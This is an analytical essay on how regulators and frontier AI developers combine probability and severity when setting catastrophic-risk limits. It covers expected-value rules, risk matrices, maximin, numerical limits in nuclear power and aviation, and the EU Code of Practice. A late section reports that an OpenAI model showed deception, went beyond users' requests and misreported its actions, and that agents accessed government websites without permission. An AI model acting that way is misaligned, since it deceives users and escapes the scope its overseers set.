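The simplest rule, as Gasiola and colleagues describe it, is to multiply each possible event's probability by its severity and add up the results. A death counts the same whether the person dies alone or with a million others. Over many decisions about unrelated hazards, a government that followed this rule would save the most lives for its money.

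B is 10,000 times less likely than A but would kill 10,000 times as many people, so its severity offsets its low probability and the two have equal expected deaths. It is harder to decide whether B should still count as worse than A, and whether C, with a hundredth of the expected deaths, should ever take priority over A.

American negligence law has a version of the same rule. Judge Learned Hand stated it in a 1947 case about an unattended barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on whether the burden of a precaution was less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. At $10 million a life, a million deaths are a loss of $10 trillion, so a 1 in 100,000 chance of that loss each year justifies spending up to $100 million a year on a precaution that removes the danger completely. If the precaution only halved the danger, the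 limit would be $50 million a year.

The assessors' estimates, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million, would justify spending anywhere from $10 billion down to $1 million a year. The top of the range matters most. If there is a 1 percent chance that the true figure is 1 in 1,000, and the danger is otherwise negligible, the average is 1 in 100,000. An analyst who dismissed the 1 in 1,000 figure as too speculative would then omit almost all of hazard B's expected loss. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, warns that cost-benefit analysis can go badly wrong in this way when nobody can quantify the chance of a catastrophe, and gives runaway AI as an example.

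Gasiola and colleagues find another gap, which they call a "blind spot". A harm can be extreme but so unlikely that its probability multiplied by its severity is small, and a regulator then classes it as a minimal risk. Hazard C has the same expected deaths as a machine that kills one person every ten years, but few governments would treat the two alike. Gasiola and colleagues think this is partly because the multiplication leaves out other factors that matter to a decision, such as the benefits of an AI system and the cost of regulating it.

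### Severity first or probability first

One way to close the gap is to assess severity before probability. Under the severity-first approach that Gasiola and colleagues describe, a regulator sets a minimum severity and spends money on estimating probabilities only for the AI systems that exceed it. A probability-first approach reverses this order. A regulator using the severity-first approach doesn't need a common unit for every harm, because it only has to rank harms from mild to grave.

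The order of the two checks matters because a hazard that fails the first is never checked against the second limit. Suppose the regulator in the example acts on any remaining hazard with more than one expected death a year. If it checked severity first, it would act only on B, because A is too small to examine and C is too unlikely to exceed one expected death a year. If it checked probability first, it would act only on A.

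Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act implies a severity-first approach. Article 5 prohibits some practices regardless of how likely the harm is, whereas under a test of expected harm alone, a grave but very unlikely violation of rights could pass as a mild risk. For example, Article 5 bans the police, with some exceptions, from using live facial recognition and similar systems in public places. It also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only if they cause significant harm or are "reasonably likely" to. Gasiola and colleagues read that condition as a second step, after the legislature has judged severity. Similarly, the Act's list of high-risk uses covers those that could do serious damage, and a provider can then get its own system off the list by showing that it poses no significant risk.

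They combine severity with a "balancing analysis" of four things: the expected risk without regulation, the benefits of the system's purpose, how far regulation would reduce the risk, and what regulation would cost. This explains why the Act bans emotion recognition at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons. They also accept that a very low probability can move a system to a lower risk class, where the law regulates it instead of banning it.

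Their argument explains the Act's structure better than it shows how the Act treats improbable harms. A police camera that matches faces interferes with the privacy of everyone who walks past, so the probability of that harm is close to 100 percent. The legislature may have left probability out of the ban because it was obviously high. We can therefore infer little from the ban about how the Act treats a harm with a 1 in 100,000 chance.

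The duties for the most capable models come from other articles and other laws, but they also start with the scale of the harm. Under these laws, severity seems to come first in determining which harms a developer must examine, but it doesn't determine what the developer should do next. For example, B and C are both severe enough to pass the first check, even though B is 100 times as likely.

The approach can also miss serious hazards if the first limit is too high. In the example, the regulator never looks at Hazard A, which has a 65 percent chance of killing 100 people at least once in the next ten years.

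### How a matrix can rank hazards wrongly

A risk matrix is a grid with bands of probability along one side and bands of severity along the other. Companies like matrices because assessors can often agree that an event is "rare" even when they could not defend a specific estimate such as "1 in 100,000".

In the matrix behind the table, a chance below 1 in 10,000 scores 1, a chance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 scores 2, and a higher chance scores 3. Up to 1,000 deaths score 1, up to 100,000 score 2, and more score 3. B and C fall in the same cell, so the matrix does not show the difference between them.

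A matrix can also reverse the order of two hazards. A 1 in 5,000 chance of 2,000 deaths scores 2 for probability and 2 for severity, for a combined score of 4. It therefore outranks B, although B has 25 times the expected deaths and would kill 500 times as many people if it occurred.

Better design removes much of the problem. If each band covers a factor of ten, and the assessor adds the scores instead of multiplying them, the total roughly follows expected harm. A and B then tie, with C two steps below them. Defenders of matrices can also argue that a rough grid is less misleading than an unsupported precise number. That is a good reason to use a matrix for a first discussion, but a weaker one for releasing a model because its hazards fell in a green cell.

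### Giving large disasters extra weight

Some rules deliberately treat one disaster that kills a million people as worse than a million separate deaths. One simple way to do this is to raise the number of deaths to a power greater than 1. With a power of 1.2, B scores about six times as high as A, even though their expected deaths are equal. With a power of 1.5, A and C tie. With a power of 2, C scores 100 times as high as A. Nobody can measure the right power, so the order of A and C depends on which power one chooses.

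The choice can lead to more deaths. With a power of 1.2, a regulator would see B as equal to a 63 percent yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 people, even though the accident has 63 expected deaths a year and B has 10. A regulator who could remove only one of these risks would be indifferent between them, so anyone who wants the extra weight needs a good reason for it.

Irreversibility is the most common one, but it needs care. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in a sense, since nobody can get back an afternoon spent playing tennis. In one of the two meanings he finds more useful, an irreversible loss is different in kind from others, as when a species dies out. This is a reason to think about the loss differently, but it doesn't give a regulator a particular weight to use.

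The other meaning comes from economics. When people expect to learn more, it can be worth giving something up to keep their choices open. For example, an investor might buy land with gold that is still too expensive to mine. A developer can shut down a model it offers as an online service, but it can't recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Delaying the download may be worth it if six months of testing could show whether the 1 in 1,000 figure is right. If no test could settle the question, the delay would not provide that information.

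Societies also learn from disasters. After hazard A occurred, investigators would look for the cause and hospitals would improve their defenses, so the toll of 10 deaths a year would probably fall. Hazard B would kill a million people before anyone learned a similar lesson, and extinction would leave nobody to learn it.

Large losses are also hard to insure. An insurer can cover many unrelated accidents because only a few happen in any year, and everyone's premiums pay for them. The deaths in B would all happen at once. An insurer collecting $100 million a year for B would need 100,000 years to save the $10 trillion. Liability doesn't solve the problem either, because a company worth $20 billion can't lose more than that. B therefore costs the company at most $200,000 a year on average, a five-hundredth of the expected harm to everyone else. These limits are a strong argument for requiring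 precautions in advance, but they don't show that each death should count for more.

Most of these reasons involve something that a plain count of deaths leaves out. For example, a million deaths in one country could overwhelm its hospitals and food supply, causing many more deaths. An assessor could estimate those extra deaths, add the value of waiting for better information, and still multiply the result by its probability. Raising the number of deaths to the power 1.2 is a crude substitute for these estimates and is harder to check.

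### Fat tails

The next argument for extra weight concerns how quickly disasters become less likely as they get bigger. If every tenfold increase in deaths cuts the probability tenfold, a 10 percent chance of 100 deaths comes with a 1 percent chance of 1,000, and so on down to a 1 in 100,000 chance of a million. Hazards A and B are both on this list, and each step adds another 10 expected deaths. If the probability fell a hundredfold at each step instead, the second step would add 1 expected death and the third 0.1, and an assessor could safely ignore the rest.

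The first list has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of extreme events falls more slowly than exponentially as their severity increases. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that fat tails are hard to avoid when people have little experience of a danger. They have to estimate the odds from limited data, and because the estimate is uncertain, they should assign extreme outcomes a higher probability than it alone would suggest. More data mainly improve knowledge of ordinary outcomes, because extreme ones rarely appear in the record.

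Weitzman then combined the fat tail with a standard assumption that each further loss reduces welfare more as a society gets poorer. As disasters get worse, the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected value of protecting the future has no upper limit. He called this the "dismal theorem". To get a finite answer, he had to limit how bad things could get, and the answer then depended heavily on that limit. In one example, a society values its survival at 1,000 times its consumption, about ten times the usual ratio for an individual life. It would give up about 83 percent of its consumption to avoid a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ended all life.

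Weitzman described the theorem as a "generalized precautionary principle" for dangers with no known limit. He objected to treating small and imprecise probabilities as exactly zero, because any cut-off is arbitrary and may exclude the outcomes that matter most. The theorem does not apply where people already know the damage has a limit.

The economist Nordhaus (2010) replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that Weitzman's theorem needs very strong assumptions. The tail has to be fat enough, and the harm has to grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus thought the second assumption unrealistic. It implies that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. In practice, societies accept a tiny chance of disaster when removing it would be ruinous.

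Nordhaus also distinguished two ways rare events can affect a decision, using the example of how far from a fault line people should be allowed to build. Planners might start with earthquakes that happen once a century and choose a distance of 100 meters. If they then consider rarer earthquakes, the best distance may rise and settle at some figure, which Nordhaus called "weak tail dominance". Under "strong tail dominance", the distance keeps rising as they consider ever rarer earthquakes, to 200 meters, then 400, then 1,000, and never settles. He looked at ancient climate data and past economic collapses and found no case of the strong kind. He added that Weitzman's theorem contains no policies. If nothing could stop the very largest asteroids, they should have no effect on spending to stop asteroids.

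This last point is useful for AI, because a precaution deserves credit only for the harm it prevents. Nordhaus's evidence is less useful, since there is no ancient record of advanced AI. But the number of deaths has an upper limit. The list that runs through A and B stops short of the world's 8 billion people, and its total is about 80 expected deaths a year. That total becomes unlimited only if people also count an unlimited number of future lives or treat the end of civilization as an unlimited loss.

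The weak version of tail dominance therefore seems the better guide. Rare catastrophes could make up most of the risk from a model, so an assessment that leaves them out could be wrong by a large factor, but this does not justify unlimited spending. In 2009, Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among possible catastrophes. He thought them much less pressing than climate change, though he admitted that this might be little more than intuition.

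### Planning for the worst case

Unlike the rules so far, maximin does not require even a rough probability. Under this rule, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrated it with a choice between two options. The first leads to either getting $100 or being shot, and the second to either getting $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who has no idea of the odds would be wise to take the second.

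In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) gave three reasons for taking precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophe is possible. People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected value of a catastrophic loss is. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. And some dangers are uncertain as well as severe. The first two reasons need no special weight on severity, because they correct mistakes in applying the ordinary expected-value rule. Only the third could justify maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case.

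In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) takes up that third reason and discusses AI directly. He starts from the philosopher John Rawls's three conditions for maximin: the chooser can't assign reliable probabilities, cares very little about gaining more than the safe option offers, and risks hardly acceptable outcomes under the other options. Gardiner based a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threat must be realistic.

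AI may meet the first and third conditions, but the second is harder to meet. Sunstein writes that eliminating the worst cases of AI would also mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. Maximin is controversial only when following it means giving up a lot. If the gains were small, the rule would be almost trivial, since anyone would pay a dollar to avoid a possible catastrophe.

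Some economists object to maximin on other grounds. They say it makes sense only for people with an infinite fear of risk, who would give up a near-certain fortune to avoid a one-in-a-million disaster. Sunstein replies that this example gives the odds, while maximin is meant for cases where no odds are available. Milton Friedman denied that such cases exist, because people's choices show what probabilities they have in mind. Sunstein answers that an observer could also work out probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but this wouldn't mean that the dogs know the odds.

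Sunstein concedes more to the objection that complete uncertainty is rare. Regulators can usually give a range of probabilities, and sometimes a range is enough to decide. With the assessors' range for the million-death event, a precaution that removed the danger would be worth $500,000 a year even at 1 in 10 million, but not $20 billion a year even at 1 in 1,000. For costs between those amounts, the range doesn't settle the question, and regulators would have to use judgment. Sunstein would then ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by avoiding it.

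Sunstein concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are not hugely different, and choosing the safer option does not cause extremely large losses. A six-month delay for a model that does little more than its competitors might meet these conditions. A permanent ban on a model that is finding new medicines probably would not. In an earlier essay, *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein was less favorable to the rule, finding that it would generally reduce well-being. He found it attractive if the worst cases are very bad and fairly likely, if they are so bad that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports removing them anyway, or if there is real uncertainty or a fat tail.

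### When tiny probabilities take over

If severity gets extra weight, the least likely hazards can dominate every decision, and anyone can invent more of them. A one-in-a-trillion chance per year of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 0.008 expected deaths a year. But if a regulator squares the number of deaths before multiplying by the probability, this hazard scores more than six times as high as B. The regulator would then have to move money from B to this hazard, even though it might never happen.

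Druzin and colleagues argue that states must regulate against extinction by AI. Their argument is open to this objection because it relies partly on general agreement that the risk is "non-zero", but so is the risk of countless other feared events.

One reply is to demand evidence before giving severity any extra weight, as the German court did with the collider and as Gardiner does when he asks for realistic threats. Sunstein points out that people who dismiss a threat as unrealistic are already judging its probability. But that judgment is far easier than deciding whether the probability is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million. Another reply is to keep the extra weight small. With a power of 1.2, the one-in-a-trillion extinction scores about 0.8, below even C.

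Weitzman faced the same objection, since his theorem might seem to apply to every imaginable disaster. He answered that each disaster needs its own analysis. He estimated that an extreme climate disaster over the next two centuries was thousands of times more likely than a large asteroid strike, whose probability is much better known. On this view, two equally large harms can deserve very different treatment because people know more about one of them.

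Maximin is harder to apply when there are many hazards. Sunstein imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with many lesser dangers, some of them 90 percent likely. The society could spend everything on the first catastrophe and have nothing left for a danger that is almost certain to occur. A developer with a fixed safety budget has the same problem on a smaller scale.

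Inaction can also lead to catastrophe. *Paralyzing Principle* makes this point against strong precaution in general, and Sunstein's later essays add that new technology may bring "miracles", which are enormous benefits with a small or unknown probability. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a natural epidemic that would kill a million people, and the model in the running example would help doctors prevent one such epidemic in five. Releasing the model would then save 20 expected lives a year and cause 10 expected deaths. Extra weight on severity would not change the comparison, because both catastrophes are the same size. Maximin would not settle the choice either, since the worst outcome of each option is at least a million deaths.

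The best reply is that the evidence for the two catastrophes is rarely equally good. A developer that claims its model would prevent epidemics should have to support that claim as carefully as its assessors support their estimate of the danger. Often only one of the two claims will meet that standard. The developer may also be able to get most of the benefit without most of the danger, for instance by giving the model to medical researchers first. If both claims are well supported, comparing them requires probabilities as well as severity.

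### What the Code leaves open

The European Commission's Code does not prescribe any one of these rules. Measure 3.4 allows signatories to report a risk in any adequate format, such as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, but it contains no formula, no standard bands for a matrix and no weighting for very large harms. Under Recital (i), signatories are to settle doubts about the Code's lists of risks partly by looking at "the probability and severity of harm", but the recital does not specify how to combine them either.

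This flexibility is useful because a single formula could force developers to invent numbers for harms such as large-scale manipulation. But the format can hide which rule a company used. If a company files hazard B as "moderate", the AI Office can't tell whether it multiplied probability by severity, used a matrix, or gave severity extra weight. A company can also wait until it has seen its scores and then pick the rule that suits it.

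The Code requires signatories to judge a model's overall systemic risk as well as each risk separately, which creates another difficulty. Expected deaths are easy to add, and A, B and C together come to 20.1 a year, as long as no event is counted twice. But a developer that reports its risks in words has no obvious way to add "moderate" to "unlikely" and "high". It needs some other method for judging the total, which the Code requires it to describe and justify in its framework.

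A probability distribution keeps the most information. It could show a 10 percent chance of 100 deaths and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a million deaths without merging them into one score. It could also show how unsure the assessors are about each figure. The AI Office could then apply a different rule from the developer's and see whether the result changes.

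## Setting the level of risk that may not be exceeded

A developer that ranks hazards learns which one is worst, but not whether its risk is low enough to release the model. It also needs a limit, meaning a level of risk above which it may not proceed. Public bodies have set numerical limits for nuclear power, aviation and the chemical industry. None of the AI laws contains a numerical limit, so each developer sets its own.

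### Limits that public bodies set

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) based its 1986 safety goals on the risks people already faced. Accidents of all kinds killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year. The NRC decided that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to that risk for the average person living nearby, or about 1 in 2 million per year. Nobody can observe a risk that small, so the NRC also uses targets that are easier to check, such as a chance of reactor core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year.

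A limit on the risk to one person does not account for how many people might die together, so a plant beside a village and a plant beside a city could both meet it. British nuclear regulators therefore added a target for large accidents. The chance that a site causes an accident with 100 or more deaths, including later deaths from cancer, should be below 1 in 100,000 per year, and the long-term aim is 1 in 10 million.

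Aviation regulators started from the accident record, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, with roughly a tenth caused by failures of aircraft systems. They wanted new airliners to do no worse, so they capped the combined probability of such failures at 1 in 10 million per flight hour. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the cap equally among them, which limited each to about 1 in a billion per flight hour. Less severe failures have looser limits, such as 1 in 10 million for a failure that might kill a few people on board. Regulators also reject any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is, so that an airliner's safety never depends on one calculation.

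The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published the best-known limit for industrial accidents in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people should be treated as an intolerable risk if its estimated chance is above 1 in 5,000 per year. HSE based this figure on the risk people had been prepared to tolerate around the oil and gas installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. A company whose risk is below the limit must still reduce it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

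All of these figures are based on evidence, but the evidence did not determine them. The NRC could have chosen one percent instead of a tenth of one percent, and no experiment would have shown that choice was wrong.

### How fast the limit should fall

HSE's criterion covers any accident that kills at least 50 people so, taken literally, it sets the same limit for 50 deaths as for a million. Anyone who wants a stricter limit for larger accidents has to choose how fast the limit should fall as the number of deaths rises. The next table extends HSE's figure in two ways.

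| Deaths | Yearly limit if it falls in proportion to deaths | Yearly limit if it falls with the square of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 500 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |

Both limits are straight lines on a graph with logarithmic scales. The proportional limit has a slope of -1, which means it holds expected deaths constant as accidents get larger. Fifty deaths at an annual probability of 1 in 5,000 and 5,000 deaths at 1 in 500,000 both come to 0.01 expected deaths a year. The limit therefore gives catastrophes no extra weight, even though it gets much stricter as accidents get larger.

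The square line has a slope of -2 and does express an aversion to catastrophe. It allows the 5,000-death accident only 0.0001 expected deaths a year, so each death in that accident counts 100 times as much as a death in the smaller one. A regulator would give the same extra weight by squaring the number of deaths before multiplying by the probability.

Dutch planners long used a slope of -2. Their guideline for a hazardous site was 1 in 100,000 per year for accidents with 10 or more deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 or more, and 1 in a billion for 1,000 or more. At 50 deaths, the guideline is 1 in 2.5 million per year, which is 500 times stricter than the British figure. Dutch local authorities could exceed the guideline if they gave reasons, which makes the contrast a little smaller. But engineers in the two countries estimate the chance of an explosion in much the same way, so most of the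 gap comes from how much risk each government was willing to accept.

The psychologists Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff argued in 1984 that no slope captures what people care about. A train crash that kills many people may cause little alarm beyond the families, while a small accident in a new technology can alarm a whole country because people take it as a sign of more to come. If they are right, a steep slope is a poor way to represent public concern about AI. The slope still matters, because a regulator with a numerical limit has to choose one.

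For a million deaths, even the milder line gives a limit of 1 in 100 million per year. In the running example, the assessors' best estimate of 1 in 100,000 is 1,000 times that limit, and their most optimistic figure of 1 in 10 million is still ten times the limit. A limit can therefore decide a case that a balancing test leaves undecided, as it does here, where every figure in the assessors' range exceeds it.

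That result warrants caution. HSE intended its criterion for industrial sites with people living nearby, and a million deaths is 20,000 times the toll of the accident in that criterion. The calculation also doesn't count lives the model might save.

It is also difficult to prove that a system meets the limit. By Ord and colleagues' reasoning, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw in the safety argument can leave a risk of about 1 in a million, which is 100 times the limit. If a developer has two truly independent arguments of that quality, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, and the remaining risk is about 1 in a billion. A limit this strict would therefore amount to a ban for any developer whose case rests on one line of evidence.

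### Tiers, margins and the duty not to proceed

Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's Code leaves the limit to the company. For each systemic risk, the company defines tiers based on what a model can do. For biological weapons, the lowest tier might cover a model that can explain published research, the next a model that can correct a novice's laboratory mistakes, and the highest a model that can guide the whole project. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Without that condition, a company could set its highest tier at a level its model had already reached.

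The company may also include the model's "propensities" (how it tends to behave) and estimates of risk. It can use something other than tiers only if tiers don't suit the risk and the risk is not one of the four that the Code always treats as systemic.

A company may still be able to release a model that reaches a high tier, since strong safeguards may make up for a dangerous ability. The company's framework has to outline the safeguards each tier would call for and explain how the company uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is "acceptable", a term the Code does not define. It also has to justify why this method ensures that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.

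Companies must apply their criteria with a safety margin, which is extra distance from the limit to allow for error. Measure 4.1 gives three reasons for this margin. The danger may change, for example if a model becomes more capable after the assessment. The assessment may be wrong, since testers may have failed to draw out the model's full ability and similar assessments have been inaccurate before. And safeguards may work less well than expected, since people can get around them or switch them off.

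Suppose a company's highest risk tier for biological weapons starts at 60 percent on a test of laboratory planning, and its new model scores 45 percent. With earlier models, outside experts usually scored 10 points higher than the company's own testers, and new tools later added another 8. The company should add both to the new model's score and treat it as 63 percent, which puts the model in the highest tier. It should also allow for its safeguards becoming less effective. Suppose its filter stops 99 percent of dangerous requests in testing, but attackers have cut similar filters to 90 percent within months. If the same happens to this filter, ten times as many dangerous requests will get through as the company planned for.

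Safety margins are easier to set for aircraft than for AI models. Engineers work out the heaviest load a wing should meet in service and design it to bear one and a half times as much. They can check this by bending a real wing in a test hall, sometimes until it breaks. AI developers cannot push a model until it causes a catastrophe, and the Code does not specify a figure like one and a half. A margin is also measured from a limit, and a company that is free to choose its own limit can set a loose one and still adopt a generous margin.

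Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to develop, use or sell a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. A company could therefore have to stop a training run before it had a product to sell. If the risks are not acceptable, or the company can reasonably foresee that they soon will not be, it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

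Under Measure 7.2, the company has to give the AI Office details of its safety margins and describe the foreseeable conditions in which its justification would no longer hold. That description could be very useful to a regulator. If a company writes that its reasoning depends on nobody finding a reliable way around its filter, the AI Office knows to ask questions when someone reports finding one.

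### Why developers limit capabilities instead of probabilities

Traffic law limits speed as a proxy for the chance of killing someone. Drivers and police can measure speed, and decades of crash records connect it to deaths. Developers similarly limit capabilities because they can test a model's abilities before release and decide in advance which safeguards to add when it reaches a certain score. But they have no comparable records to show how many deaths to expect from a model that scores 60 percent on a test of laboratory planning.

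Companies may also have a legal motive to avoid stating precise risk limits. If a developer wrote "we accept a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a million deaths", lawyers for any future victim could use that sentence against it. A phrase such as "meaningful uplift" is much safer for the company. In the 2026 version of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may expose companies to liability, but regard this as the accountability that the frameworks are supposed to provide.

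Severity still plays a part in these thresholds, mostly at the beginning, when it helps determine which dangers a company watches. OpenAI's framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's framework set a threshold for misuse of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. As Stelling and colleagues point out about OpenAI, however, it remains unclear what probability of such harm the company would accept, which is the second step of a severity-first approach.

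When a company decides that its safeguards are good enough, it accepts whatever risk remains, even if it never names an acceptable probability. If it doesn't write down the level of risk it accepts, outsiders can't criticize that level, and they can't easily tell when it has changed.

### What the developers' frameworks contain

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI tested how far companies had gone toward stating a limit. They read the safety frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after an international summit in Seoul in 2024, and scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, from 0 percent (the company never mentioned the subject) to 100 percent. Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others checked all the scores for consistency. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

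The median framework scored 18 percent overall, and the best, Anthropic's, scored 34 percent. Meta scored highest on defining its risk tolerance, which is the most risk a company is willing to accept, but it still received only 22 percent. OpenAI followed with 16 percent and xAI with 13 percent.

Most of the companies could describe the outcomes they wanted to avoid. Eight of the twelve scored 25 percent or more on that criterion, and Meta, which listed catastrophic outcomes for each kind of risk, scored 75 percent. Stelling and colleagues also looked for a tolerance that combined severity with probability. No company had one, and none scored above 10 percent on that criterion. Nor did any company describe a process for setting one, such as asking the public or outside experts. Google DeepMind explicitly declined to attach acceptance criteria to its thresholds for misaligned models, which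 it described as exploratory.

In these documents, companies often identified which abilities would worry them, but none gave a measurable standard for how well its protections against misuse would then have to work, such as a maximum rate at which attackers could get past them.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks loosened the limits further by allowing each company to judge its safeguards partly by what competitors were doing. Under Anthropic's framework, if another developer had released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, since it would be adding little to the total risk. This reasoning is sound for one company making one decision, but if ten companies follow it in turn, each can truthfully call its own contribution small while the total grows far beyond what any of them would have accepted at the start.

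Companies can also rewrite their limits. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI removed specific capability thresholds that had appeared in a draft of its framework, and its Grok 4 model exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. Such a change may have a good explanation, but the Code would at least require a signatory to record how and why it had changed its framework.

The scores should be read with some caution. Stelling and colleagues graded what companies wrote, so a careful company with a short document could score lower than a careless one with a long document. They took their criteria from a framework that SaferAI had adapted from nuclear power, aviation and other industries, and they call it an aspirational benchmark for a young field. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. Some of the scores are also out of date, since Anthropic replaced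 its policy in February 2026, after the assessment had closed.

This does little to weaken the finding about tolerances, because a missing number is easy to verify under any benchmark. The usual remedy of copying the best competitor would not supply the number. A company that adopted the strongest practice found for each criterion would score 54 percent overall, three times the median, but it would still not have defined an acceptable probability of catastrophe, because none of the companies assessed had done so.

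### How OpenAI applied its own limit

In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). This was a rare public example of a developer holding back a finished model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking with them. OpenAI had previously described it as state-of-the-art in fields including software engineering and cybersecurity, so withholding it was probably expensive.

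Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that OpenAI's latest model had become more persistent at finishing tasks and that the company had to weigh this ability against unauthorized behavior. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission. The company said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

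These decisions show that a company can act on its own limit before anyone is hurt and without a regulator's order. The pause in training went further than a limit on releases would have required. It resembles signatories' duty not to proceed under Measure 4.2, which also covers development.

Outsiders learned much less about where the limit was. Jain said only that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives the clearest clue. It reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous model on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorized scope and whether it accurately reported what it had done. If the test was whether the new model behaved at least as well as the old one, it is a sensible way to catch a decline, but it doesn't show whether the old model was safe enough. A company that started with a poor model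 could pass every time by making each new one slightly better.

The tests also concerned the model's behavior, and most capability thresholds would have missed the problem. A model can stay within every capability limit and still be too willing to deceive its users. The Code allows companies to include propensities in their tiers but does not require it, which looks like a weakness after this case.

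On the same day, OpenAI published guidelines for the documents it thinks developers should prepare before continuing an advanced training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that these should ideally amount to safety cases. The company called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behavior appears at each level of capability. On that account, OpenAI's decision rested more on its staff's judgment than on a demonstrated level of risk. That judgment may well have been right, but another company, or OpenAI in a worse financial year, could have released the model after seeing the same two test results.

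### Who should decide

Britain has a numerical risk limit for chemical plants but not for AI. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that the governing Labour Party promised in 2024 to introduce binding rules for developers of the most powerful models but has not done so. The UK AI Security Institute tests models, but companies cooperate voluntarily.

A cross-party committee of MPs objected to this arrangement in November 2026. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British AI safety policy, starting with missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The MPs wrote that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". They want Britain's research, innovation and academic institutions to inform those decisions.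 They noted that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the public assessment of a model differs from the company's. The list also includes the lack of a power to halt deployment and weak safeguards for irreversible releases.

The argument for public limits is strongest when a harm is severe and widely shared. If a model caused a million deaths, most of the people killed would never have used it or earned anything from it. The company that released it would receive the profits but bear only a small part of the loss. Even if the company knows more about the model than anyone else, it has no special claim to decide how much danger strangers should live with.

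Only a public body can also limit the total risk. Aviation regulators could divide the risk they allowed among 100 kinds of failure because one authority approves the whole aircraft. If a country wanted to keep the yearly chance of a million deaths from AI below 1 in 100 million, and ten companies sold comparable models, it could allow each company only about a tenth of that risk. No company can work out its share without knowing what the others are doing, and none has the authority to make the others keep to their shares.

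Some developers now accept part of this. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities and mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, with governments keeping authority over the requirements. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, calls for "evolving" limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, with developers having to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Downes (2026), in a short commentary of the same title, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair to the extent that the limits can keep moving, at least until someone settles who may move them, but it is too harsh about the safeguard requirement, which could stop a developer if somebody else judged whether the safeguards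 were sufficient.

The case for letting developers set their own thresholds begins with scientific uncertainty. Competent teams can differ a hundredfold on the probability of a catastrophe, so a statutory limit of 1 in 100 million would mostly reward the company with the most optimistic assessors. A limit on capabilities would be easier to check, but the tests go out of date within months, and legislatures seldom act that fast. Officials might also pick the wrong test and leave developers working towards it for years. Companies that set their own thresholds can try different methods and copy what works. Stelling and colleagues grant that discretion may be pragmatic while so much is technically uncertain. They also suggest that developers may score badly on risk analysis because the necessary methods don't exist yet.

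Voluntary arrangements also have support in Washington. In October 2026, the White House and several leading companies released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called this path toward self-regulation "in many ways a positive step" but noted that it leaves other questions about the most advanced models unanswered.

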